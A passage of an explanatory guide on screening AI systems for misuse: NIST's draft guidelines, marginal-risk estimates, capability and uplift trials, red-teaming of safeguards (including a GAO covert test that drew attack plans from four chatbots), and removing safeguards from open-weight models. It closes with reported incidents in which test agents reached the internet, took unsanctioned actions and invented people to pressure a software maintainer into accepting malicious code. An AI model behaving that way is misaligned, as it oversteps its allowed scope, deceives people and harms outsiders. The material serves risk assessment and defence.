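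These were predictions, and the researchers didn't make any of the molecules. A would-be poisoner with such a list would still have to obtain ingredients, make the compound without being harmed, and find a way to use it. In a reply, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons as unreasonable, given how many chemical warfare agents already exist.

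Even if he is right about the size of the risk, the case shows why narrow systems need screening. The company used the system for legitimate work, and its staff hadn't seriously considered misuse until they had a reason to try it. No official definition would have prompted them to consider it. The company also couldn't have relied on the usual protections of a chatbot, because a molecule generator has no conversation in which to refuse a request.

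NIST acknowledges in a footnote that people can misuse many smaller, specialised models, but leaves those models outside its guidelines. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked NIST in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, as with chatbots. That distinction helps with screening. A molecule generator does only a few things, so a chemist and a security specialist could probably list its dangerous uses in an afternoon.

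### A screening procedure

NIST's guidelines, known as AI 800-1, are the most convenient starting point. They set seven objectives for developers, and Objective 1 is to identify potential misuse before developing the model. The guidelines are voluntary and still a draft. NIST released a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before the order they were based on was revoked. The second version puts more emphasis on marginal risk and takes account of comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

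A final version doesn't seem to exist. In a March update on its AI work, NIST (2026) listed AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 among its guidelines and left out 800-1. The draft isn't quite dead, because ExecutiveGov reports that NIST plans to use it in guidance on securing AI systems. But a supplier that claims to "comply with NIST AI 800-1" is claiming to follow a draft, and a buyer should ask which parts. (Readers looking for later work will find the group that wrote it under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).)

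Objective 1 covers the first four steps below, and the fifth comes from Objective 5.

1. List what the system can do. Include its tools and anything a user could easily make it do by changing its settings or training it further.
2. Write a threat profile for each serious misuse.
3. Estimate the marginal risk of each one, meaning the risk beyond what the same person could do with other available tools.
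4. Check which barriers already stand in that person's way, and whether the system weakens any of them.
5. Decide whether to release the system, restrict it, redesign it or withhold it.

A developer has to take the first step before the model exists. NIST suggests looking at *proxy models*, similar models that are already in use. The developer collects evidence of how often people misuse them, how helpful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. Weaker models are also worth including, because if one of them already poses a risk, the new model probably will too. Experts can also experiment with unfinished versions of the new model during training.

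A threat profile should name a particular kind of attacker and describe each task leading to the harm. A profile that says only "terrorists could misuse it" is too vague to test. NIST distinguishes states, organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors with little expertise. These groups differ in skills, time, access to materials and ability to get round safeguards. One capability may need several profiles because, for example, a criminal gang and a government would make different uses of a tool that finds software flaws.

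Most systems don't need a long analysis. NIST considers detailed chemical and biological profiles necessary mainly when a model may extend what malicious actors can do, and suggests simpler comparisons for other models. The hospital's X-ray model might help someone fake an insurance claim, but it's hard to write a profile in which it causes mass harm. The hospital should record that conclusion and the reasons for it, so that someone can recheck it if the model gains new functions.

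### Estimating marginal risk

Serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and an AI system may help with only some of them. Let *A* be the number of people who attempt an attack each year, and let *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ be the chance of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

*A* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ.

Marginal risk is the number of attacks with the system minus the number without it, multiplied by the harm of one attack. If the system also makes each attack more harmful, the assessor should multiply the number of attacks by the harm per attack separately for each case, then subtract.

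Here is an invented example with four steps.

| Step | Without the system | With a system that finds information | With a system that also tutors the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what to do | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Obtain the materials | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Make it work | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Carry out the attack | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All four steps | 0.27% | 0.30% | 0.90% |

A system that provides all the missing information raises the chance of success by only a ninth, because finding information was not the main difficulty. Tutoring more than triples the chance of success, which, with 100 attempts a year, raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.27 to 0.90.

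The tutor might also encourage people to try who otherwise would not have. If attempts double to 200, the expected number rises to 1.8, and more than half of the increase comes from the additional attempts. An uplift trial, which compares people's success with and without the system, would not measure this effect because the researchers decide how many people take part.

Barriers can also lower the expected number in this example. If chemical suppliers checked orders more strictly and halved the chance of obtaining materials, the number would fall from 1.8 back to 0.9.

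Nobody knows these probabilities for a real attack. NIST notes that there is little historical data on chemical and biological attacks, and that organisations may be unable to safely imitate an attacker's resources and skills. These estimates are more useful for comparing profiles and finding the step that matters most than for predicting attacks. Assessors should use ranges, record who supplied them, and note where the experts disagreed.

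### Is the information already available?

Many people who doubt that AI adds much risk point out that textbooks, journals and search engines already contain the information. Von Csefalvay makes a similar objection to the drug-discovery paper, arguing that someone who wants a chemical weapon has plenty of known ones to choose from and doesn't need 40,000 more candidates. NIST's draft partly supports the sceptics. It says that bad actors may already have tools that suit them better than a foundation model, and that controls on physical materials may have much more influence on the real risk. A state weapons programme already has expert scientists and laboratories, so a chatbot may add very little.

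The other side replies that access to scattered facts is different from having help. An amateur may not know which of two contradictory instructions is right or why an experiment failed. A model can put the facts in order, answer follow-up questions and help find the mistake. According to NIST, one barrier that a model might lower is the need for *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. NIST also suggests that a model could make a complex plan seem more manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. That could matter a great deal, since a collaborator might refuse or go to the police.

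For some harms, volume matters more than knowledge. Anyone can write one fraudulent e-mail without AI, but an agent that researches 50,000 people and writes a different e-mail to each can do far more damage without any secret information. NIST therefore asks assessors to consider changes in the scale, frequency and cost of an attack.

Much of this disagreement is about which step is hardest for a particular attacker. The sceptics' argument that "it's all on the internet" is strong when the attacker is a state, or when the main difficulty is getting a controlled material. It is much weaker for an amateur whose experiments keep failing, or for fraud at scale. An assessor should therefore require the argument to be made separately for each threat profile.

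The choice of baseline can also decide the result. NIST counts existing AI models among the alternatives an attacker already has. This makes sense for a single release, but it can hide risk that builds up over several. If ten models come out one after another and each raises the risk by 10 per cent over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the risk after the tenth release is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. An assessor can detect this cumulative increase by comparing each model with both the tools available today and a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine and a library.

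### Release, restrict, redesign or withhold

An operator can release a system normally if no threat profile combines serious harm with a meaningful increase in risk. Otherwise the choice depends largely on who needs the dangerous capability.

Restricting access works well when the legitimate users are easy to identify. A company could offer its molecule generator only to drug developers whose identity it has checked, and keep the model on its own servers. Redesign is better when the operator can remove the dangerous part without ruining the product. An operator can stop a customer-service chatbot from discussing pathogens without making it less useful, but redesigning the molecule generator would be difficult because it needs to recognise toxicity to avoid it.

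GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, describes how developers can reduce the risk of misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model further after that, monitoring its use and controlling who has access. NIST warns that such safeguards vary widely in effectiveness and are often brittle. An operator therefore needs evidence that they work before counting them as reducing the risk.

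Withholding a model makes sense when the possible harm is severe and the remaining measures would stop working once someone copied the model. This applies especially to open-weight models. NIST suggests first offering such a model through an online service to learn about its effects. It also suggests leaving a *margin of safety* between the risk estimated before release and the risk in actual use, because attackers will keep learning after release. The margin should be larger when the harm is worse or the estimate less certain.

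### Screening the laboratory supplier's agent

The agent is unusual because it can help someone obtain materials, which was the hardest step in the example above. At first, the supplier's team worries most about the agent's knowledge of chemistry, but a customer can get similar knowledge from any public chatbot.

NIST lists the screening of customers and orders among the barriers to chemical and biological misuse. Before the supplier had an agent, its sales staff did part of this screening, sometimes without thinking of it as security. They knew their regular customers and would telephone if an order looked odd. The supplier therefore has to ask whether the agent is easier to fool than the sales staff were.

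The team writes four threat profiles.

| Who and what | What the agent adds | Existing barrier | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with a stolen login orders a restricted chemical | No member of staff hears an unfamiliar voice or asks questions | Separate approval for each restricted item; no new delivery addresses | Keep both rules in the order system, where the agent can't change them |
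| A laboratory employee is refused a restricted chemical and asks for a substitute | It may suggest an unrestricted product that serves the same harmful purpose | Sales staff would ask what the product is for | Redesign: no suggested substitutes for restricted items; a chemist handles the request |
| A customer spreads a suspicious purchase over many small orders | It treats each conversation separately | Staff might remember earlier orders | Redesign: the order system checks each laboratory's total purchases |
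| A customer asks how to make a dangerous substance | Little beyond a public chatbot, unless its safeguards are weaker | The model's trained refusals | Restrict: the subject is outside the agent's tasks |

The supplier can also measure part of the marginal risk directly. Suppose sales staff questioned 40 orders last year before accepting or refusing them. The team replays those orders through the agent, with the warehouse disconnected, and finds that 34 reach a member of staff. The other six would have gone through without a question. Four of those six were purchases split into small orders, so the team gives priority to the third row of the table.

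A replay can include only orders that somebody found suspicious, and staff may have missed others. People may also behave differently when they know that an agent takes the orders. Still, the supplier can learn more from 40 real cases than from a general argument about whether chemical information is easy to find.

The team concludes that the agent is dual-use because it can access the order system. It releases the agent to registered laboratories once the new rules are in place. The team also notes that its conclusion depends on the agent's permissions, so it will have to repeat the first row if the supplier later allows new delivery addresses.

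### What a deployer can find out

The supplier didn't build the language model inside its agent, but as a deployer it can test the finished system, including its own filters and order rules, and read what the provider and independent testers have published. In its draft, NIST asks developers to publish their evaluation methods and results, and to tell deployers how they should manage misuse. NIST expects deployers to use this information as a starting point for their own assessment.

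The supplier usually can't inspect the training data or test the model without its safeguards. The provider may also have good reasons to publish little about its most worrying results. NIST advises developers to think carefully before sharing detailed threat scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios or information about specific pathogens. A deployer may therefore learn that the provider assessed biological misuse and considered the remaining risk acceptable, but not how close the decision was.

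The provider's terms of service may forbid a deployer from testing for dangerous capabilities, even if the deployer is able to do so. NIST has agreements with leading AI companies that give it privileged access to models and waive the terms of service so that its testers can try to break the safeguards. An ordinary customer has no such waiver, so it should ask for written permission before testing. It probably also lacks the specialists to interpret the model's answers.

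A deployer that runs an open-weight model itself can examine the parameters and test the model with its safeguards removed. But it also has to watch for misuse, because no provider is doing so.

Better documentation may help. In July 2026, NIST published a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, as a step towards a common standard. Contracts need work as well. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop saw a need for stronger terms on vendors' responsibilities and on notifying customers of incidents. In the meantime, a deployer can put some questions to the provider before signing:

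- Which kinds of misuse did you assess, and on which version of the model?
- Did you test it through the interface we will use, with the same safeguards?
- Which safeguards still work if we change the instructions or train the model further?
- Do you look for misuse by our customers, and will you tell us what you find?
- Will you warn us before you replace the model?

A deployer can't count a provider's refusal to answer as evidence that the model is safe, though the refusal doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. Suppose the supplier's provider won't say whether its business interface has the same safeguards as its public chatbot. The supplier assumes that a determined customer could get expert chemical advice from the agent, and rechecks its four decisions. The first and third still hold, because they depend on the order system. The other two depend on the agent recognising a forbidden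 subject, so the supplier adds a separate filter that checks each reply before the customer sees it.

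## Measuring dangerous capability and the strength of safeguards

The supplier assumed the worst because it knew neither what the language model inside its agent could do nor how well the provider's safeguards worked. These need separate measurements because whether a model refuses dangerous questions doesn't show whether it can answer them correctly. Under Objective 4 of NIST's draft guidelines, developers therefore evaluate the model on tasks drawn from their threat profiles and have a red team try to get past the safeguards.

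### From question sets to trials with people

Capability tests range from question sets that a computer can run overnight to laboratory trials that take months.

| Test | What testers do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Ask hundreds of questions with known answers and let software mark them | The model has relevant knowledge or skills | Whether anyone could put them to use |
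| Expert-graded task | Ask for longer work, such as a diagnosis of a failed experiment, and have specialists mark it | The advice is good | Whether a less skilled person could follow it |
| Realistic exercise | Have the model work through a whole chain of steps in a safe imitation of the real setting | The model can connect the steps | How it would do against real defences |
| Controlled trial | Give the model to some people at random, withhold it from others, and compare their success | How much the model helps | What happens with other people or newer models |

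NIST recommends first using cheap tests to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. If the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk, the developer moves on to more expensive and precise tests. This works as long as the cheap test is easier than the real task. For example, a model that fails basic questions about laboratory methods is unlikely to guide an amateur through an experiment, so the developer can stop there. If the model answers them well, it may still be a poor guide, and NIST warns that an alarming benchmark score may not reflect what a model can do in more realistic conditions.

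One possible reason is that experts write the questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts can ask precise questions and catch wrong answers, while novices may not know what to ask next or notice that something is missing.

A model's score on a question set can overstate or understate its capability. If the model saw some of the questions in training, its score will be too high, and the developer may pay for a trial it didn't need. NIST asks developers to measure this overlap with training data. Low effort by testers to get good answers is a more serious problem, because the score will then be too low and the developer may release a dangerous model.

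Question sets also stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of cyber tasks that require a model to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, so AISI could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

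It's best to decide before seeing any scores which results will require the next test. Specialists can set this threshold for each threat profile. The developer can also skip the most expensive tests and protect the model as though it had the dangerous capability. That is often the only practical choice, since a large trial can take longer than the time between two model releases. Hong and colleagues, for example, finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026.

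Deployers can't usually run such tests, but they can read the results of tests run by others. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models for AI developers, launched a public tracker in December with 17 benchmarks, including some on chemical and biological capability. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes, although it also sells private testing to the developers it ranks. The tracker could help the laboratory supplier choose between models, but it wouldn't show how the chosen model behaves with access to an order system.

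### Elicitation

A tester who asks each question once and accepts the first answer will underestimate most models. NIST asks evaluators to get the best performance they can by adjusting the instructions, improving the software around the model or training it further. They should also separate refusals from wrong answers. If a model refuses 40 out of 100 questions and gets 55 of the other 60 right, it scores 92 per cent on the questions it attempted, and reporting 55 per cent would understate its capability.

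Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use while working on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* studies this effect. Testers usually limit computing by setting a maximum number of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its set of cyber tasks so that it can compare models released years apart, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt without it. A tester who had only the first result might have reported a weakness that a larger token budget removed.

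Attackers may have more time, money or skill than testers, and NIST says testers should allow for this when they interpret results. One way is to plot success against effort. If the curve levels off well before the testing budget runs out, more effort of the same kind probably won't increase success. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, testers should report the result as a minimum estimate of what attackers could achieve.

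Repeated attempts are another part of the gap. Suppose a model completes an attack in 3 runs out of 10. If the true rate is 30 per cent and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Money is unlikely to stop them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of one long run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. (Against a real company, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the next four. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer has no such worry.)

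Neither calculation covers an attacker who knows a better way to use the model, so the developer needs to add a margin based on experience. If outside specialists got scores 10 to 20 points higher than the developer's own staff did with its last three models, it should assume a similar gap for the next model until specialists have tried it.

The right amount of elicitation also depends on the threat profile. Experts with unlimited tokens can show what a state programme might get from a model, but a lone amateur would probably get less. To find out how much less, researchers have to watch amateurs use the model.

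### The wet-lab trial

Most earlier public studies of this question had people plan experiments on paper. The few that included laboratory work were short or had no more than ten participants. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions.

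The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

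The trial was too small, given how difficult the tasks were, for this result to be good evidence that the models were useless. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed, but only 6.6 per cent did. They calculate that, at this lower rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

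The individual tasks are more informative. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also added an unplanned statistical analysis to use the data from all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling, though the estimated probability that the models helped is about 85 per cent.

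Multiplying the 1.42 through every step of a threat profile would be a mistake. The same analysis estimates a factor of only 1.32 for completing all three central tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, whereas multiplying 1.42 across three steps would give almost 3.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the language-model group completed the step. People with models started more tasks and got further before they stopped. It is unclear from the trial whether more of them would have finished with another month or got stuck at the same hard steps.

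Some of the difficulty was in how people used the models. Over the eight weeks, participants used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, and 40 per cent never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells. The models also made mistakes that a novice couldn't catch, often giving wrong DNA sequences or recommending the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how someone holds a flask.

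The age of the models limits what the trial can show now. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the end. Fewer wrong DNA sequences could greatly improve results on a task that many people failed, and the researchers note that newer specialist tools already make fewer such errors. People have also had another year to get used to language models. An assessor in late 2026 can cite the trial as evidence that high benchmark scores didn't lead to large gains for novices in mid-2025, but shouldn't treat 2.62 as an upper limit for a current model.

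The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants couldn't study outside their sessions. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A new trial should start with a larger pilot to find out how many people succeed without help, record intermediate steps from the beginning, and include some participants who are already good at using language models.

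### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Cyberattacks are easier to imitate safely than laboratory work, since the target can be a network that AISI built for the purpose. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so testers can measure progress even when a model doesn't finish.

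AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete attack, and AISI added more results in May.

| Model | Runs of up to 100 million tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | None complete |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | None complete; 16 steps on average |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | None complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 10 | 3 complete; 22 steps on average |
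| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 10 | 6 complete |

With ten runs, the uncertainty is large. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from 7 to 65 per cent, and a model that fails all ten could still succeed in as many as a quarter of future runs. The Decoder reported an earlier count of two successes out of ten for GPT-5.5, and one more success brought it level with the April version of Mythos Preview.

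The rise from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. Better evidence comes from AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. The April version never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new model release.

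Comparisons with older models also need care, because AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 no more than 10 million tokens, a tenth of what later models had. Part of the later models' improvement could come from the higher token limit, although AISI can compare progress among the newer models at the same number of tokens. Results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so even the best scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

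The network is easier to attack than that of a well-run company. Nobody is defending it, it lacks some common security software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. AISI is building harder networks with active defenders.

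Testers also need to know why a model failed before they rely on the result. The April version got stuck on Cooling Tower in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure gave little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment, which the network was meant to test. Testers should read the logs of failed runs to see where the model stopped, then start some new runs from just beyond that point.

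### Red-teaming the safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it complies with requests. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that safeguards affect how much of that capability an attacker can use. It reports on a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, in which almost a third of the models' responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity. A rate like this is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how long a determined person would need to get the help they want.

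To find that out, an operator needs a red team. NIST's advice covers its goal, members, resources, access and time.

The goal should be specific enough for everyone to agree on whether the team achieved it. It can also be a harmless substitute for what an attacker wants. The laboratory supplier could mark distilled water as a restricted chemical in a copy of its order system, then challenge the team to get a bottle shipped without approval. NIST adds that a substitute goal should be at least as easy as the real one. If the substitute is harder, the team's failure doesn't show that an attacker would fail at the real goal.

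NIST recommends choosing testers who are likely to get past the safeguards, based on factors such as relevant expertise and independence from the developer. Testers should have no reason to hope that the safeguards hold. A contractor who wants to be hired again might be reluctant to embarrass the supplier, so the supplier could pay a bonus each time the contractor gets past the safeguards.

The team also needs as much information as an attacker could get. A customer's employee knows how the order form works, so a red team imitating that employee should know it too. If attackers would have more time or skill than the team, NIST suggests compensating by giving the team extra access or splitting the task into pieces. It also advises testing at several levels of access to find the lowest one at which the team succeeds. The supplier should get the provider's written permission before the team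 starts.

Here is how the supplier might report such a test, with invented results.

| Goal | Team and access | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a restricted item shipped without approval | Two security testers with customer logins and a description of the order system | 80 hours in total | Not achieved |
| Get the agent to suggest a substitute for a refused chemical | One chemist with a customer login | 40 hours | First achieved after 6 hours; worked in 7 of 10 repeat attempts |
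| Get expert advice on a forbidden subject | One chemist with a customer login | 40 hours | First achieved after 29 hours; the advice was incomplete and partly wrong |

A red-team result of "not achieved in 80 hours" is more useful than "passed". A buyer can compare 80 hours with the time that people in its threat profiles might spend, and see that a team with 800 hours might have succeeded. The rule of three doesn't apply to these attempts, because red-teamers use what they learn from each one to choose the next.

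The same amount of effort can be reassuring for one profile and worrying for another. Six hours is not much effort for a laboratory employee who wants a particular chemical, so the supplier has to improve the second safeguard. If someone needs twenty-nine hours to get bad advice, that is less of a concern when the same person could get better advice elsewhere.

Effort can also fall sharply once someone has found a weakness. The first person may need 29 hours to discover it, but someone who reads about it online may need only ten minutes. NIST therefore asks developers to consider what could become public and how quickly they could respond. The supplier can measure the drop in effort by giving the chemist's private notes to a colleague and timing how long the colleague takes to repeat the result. The report should not include the notes.

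The supplier should also run a few hundred legitimate conversations through the same safeguards and count how many they wrongly block.

### The Government Accountability Office test

*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), published in November by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes a red-team exercise conducted that spring without the companies' knowledge. Investigators tested the four most-used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid.

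Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests or removing information. The investigators still obtained a plan from each in less than 12 hours. They checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. GAO withheld its prompts and didn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

The 12-hour figure is the most useful result because it measures effort. A refusal rate would have given a very different impression. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that one company told GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had received harmless answers and another third refusals, while others had led the chatbot to suggest something less harmful. Those results suggest a fairly cautious product, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

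GAO didn't measure uplift. Its summary says the information wasn't new but the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. No group of investigators tried to write the same plans with only a search engine, so the test provides no evidence for the "weeks or months". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO acknowledged a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope.

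It's also unclear how much of each plan came from a chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators combined the responses with outside sources and their own experience. An amateur might have produced a worse plan or taken longer. GAO also didn't establish that an attack would succeed. It didn't test every instruction, and it changed some of the checks for safety reasons. The plans also contained errors. One proposed date didn't match any scheduled event, and WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press story, reports that a map showed roads in the wrong place.

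The four companies said that they had improved their safeguards since the spring, and they raised different objections.

- Anthropic criticised the lack of a comparison without AI. It also objected to comparing chatbots that had faced different scenarios. GAO agreed that the results didn't support such comparisons, that there were too few trials for statistical significance, and that the test described a single point in time. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful material out of an AI system, and it asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results.
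- OpenAI said that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. It reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives.
- Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates different kinds of account differently and considered the kind GAO had used to be lower-risk.

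Google's point is fair but incomplete. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and several of these companies have released stronger models since. But stronger models can also give better help when their safeguards fail, so the results could change in either direction.

OpenAI's rerun, which nobody outside the company has verified, suggests that GPT-6 Astra handles those particular old requests better. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards overall, because it used a fixed list of requests, whereas GAO's investigators could change course when ChatGPT refused. To show that its safeguards are stronger overall, OpenAI would need a new team with the same goal and at least 12 hours.

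Despite its limits, the test shows that each of four widely used products could give a motivated team usable attack information within a day, since one success per product is enough to establish this. Measuring the added danger would require a second group with the same goal, the same number of hours and no chatbot, and experts who graded both groups' plans without knowing which group wrote them. *A Weak First Lock* adds that a chatbot's safeguards are only one layer of protection, so the danger also depends on the other defences an attacker would have to get past.

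### Open-weight models

GAO tested services that the companies control. A company can suspend an account, quickly add a filter or withdraw a model, and at least one suspended an investigator's account, although only after the testing ended. None of these measures work on an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, and AISI notes that people can often easily undo the training that makes such a model refuse requests.

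A red team that spends 40 hours talking to an open-weight model as its developer released it is therefore measuring the wrong thing. The result describes a user who leaves the safeguards in place, and a serious attacker has no reason to do that. A better test has three parts, and the developer has to finish all of them before release:

1. Measure the model's dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed, using at least the elicitation an attacker could afford.
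2. Have specialists remove the safeguards in a secure setting. Record the time, money and expertise this takes, but not the method.
3. Repeat the capability tests on the altered model, since removing safeguards can also damage useful skills.

If someone can remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred euros and leave its skills intact, the developer should base its release decision on the model's measured dangerous capability and give its refusals almost no weight. Safeguards add real protection if removing them costs more than training a comparable model from scratch. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that safeguards can probably be removed from all open-weight models, and it calls for testing their resistance to removal before release.

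AISI's tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are an example of measuring capability. On AISI's set of cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI averaged most of these results over ten runs.

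The models' safeguards hardly affected the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI still completed the evaluation. AISI made no special effort to improve either model's performance, so it considers its results slight underestimates.

Overall, AISI puts the open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without enforceable safeguards. But the estimate is based on a handful of models, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

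Price may matter as much as the lag. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts could help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model always fails at the same step. A capability report for an open-weight model should therefore include both the success rate and the cost per attempt.

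Some safeguards still work when a company runs an open-weight model as a service, because the company controls that copy. It can check requests, filter replies and close accounts. A red team can test these measures as it would for a closed model, but the results don't apply to copies run elsewhere.

Suppose the laboratory supplier replaces its provider's model with an open-weight one on its own servers. Customers still reach the model only through the agent, so the order rules and the reply filter still apply. The supplier should repeat the red-team test with the new model, including the 80 hours spent on restricted items, because the agent that submits the orders has changed even though the order rules haven't. It also needs to test what an employee with access to the servers could do, which wasn't a concern when the provider ran the model.

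## Keeping tests contained and their results valid

The supplier's red team attacks a copy of the order system. If someone forgets to disconnect that copy from the warehouse, a successful attack could send real acid to a laboratory that never ordered it. Tests of language models can cause greater harm, because testers often switch off the safeguards to find out what a model can do. An agent with an internet connection can then harm people unconnected with the test, which happened several times in 2026.

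### How tests reached real targets

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed incidents in which agents got onto the internet while working on exercises that required them to break into a practice system. The agents got onto the internet for different reasons, and each reason needs a different remedy.

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

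Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. The overall rate of 10 in 122 runs is therefore much lower than Mythos 5's rate of about one in five.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, though other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

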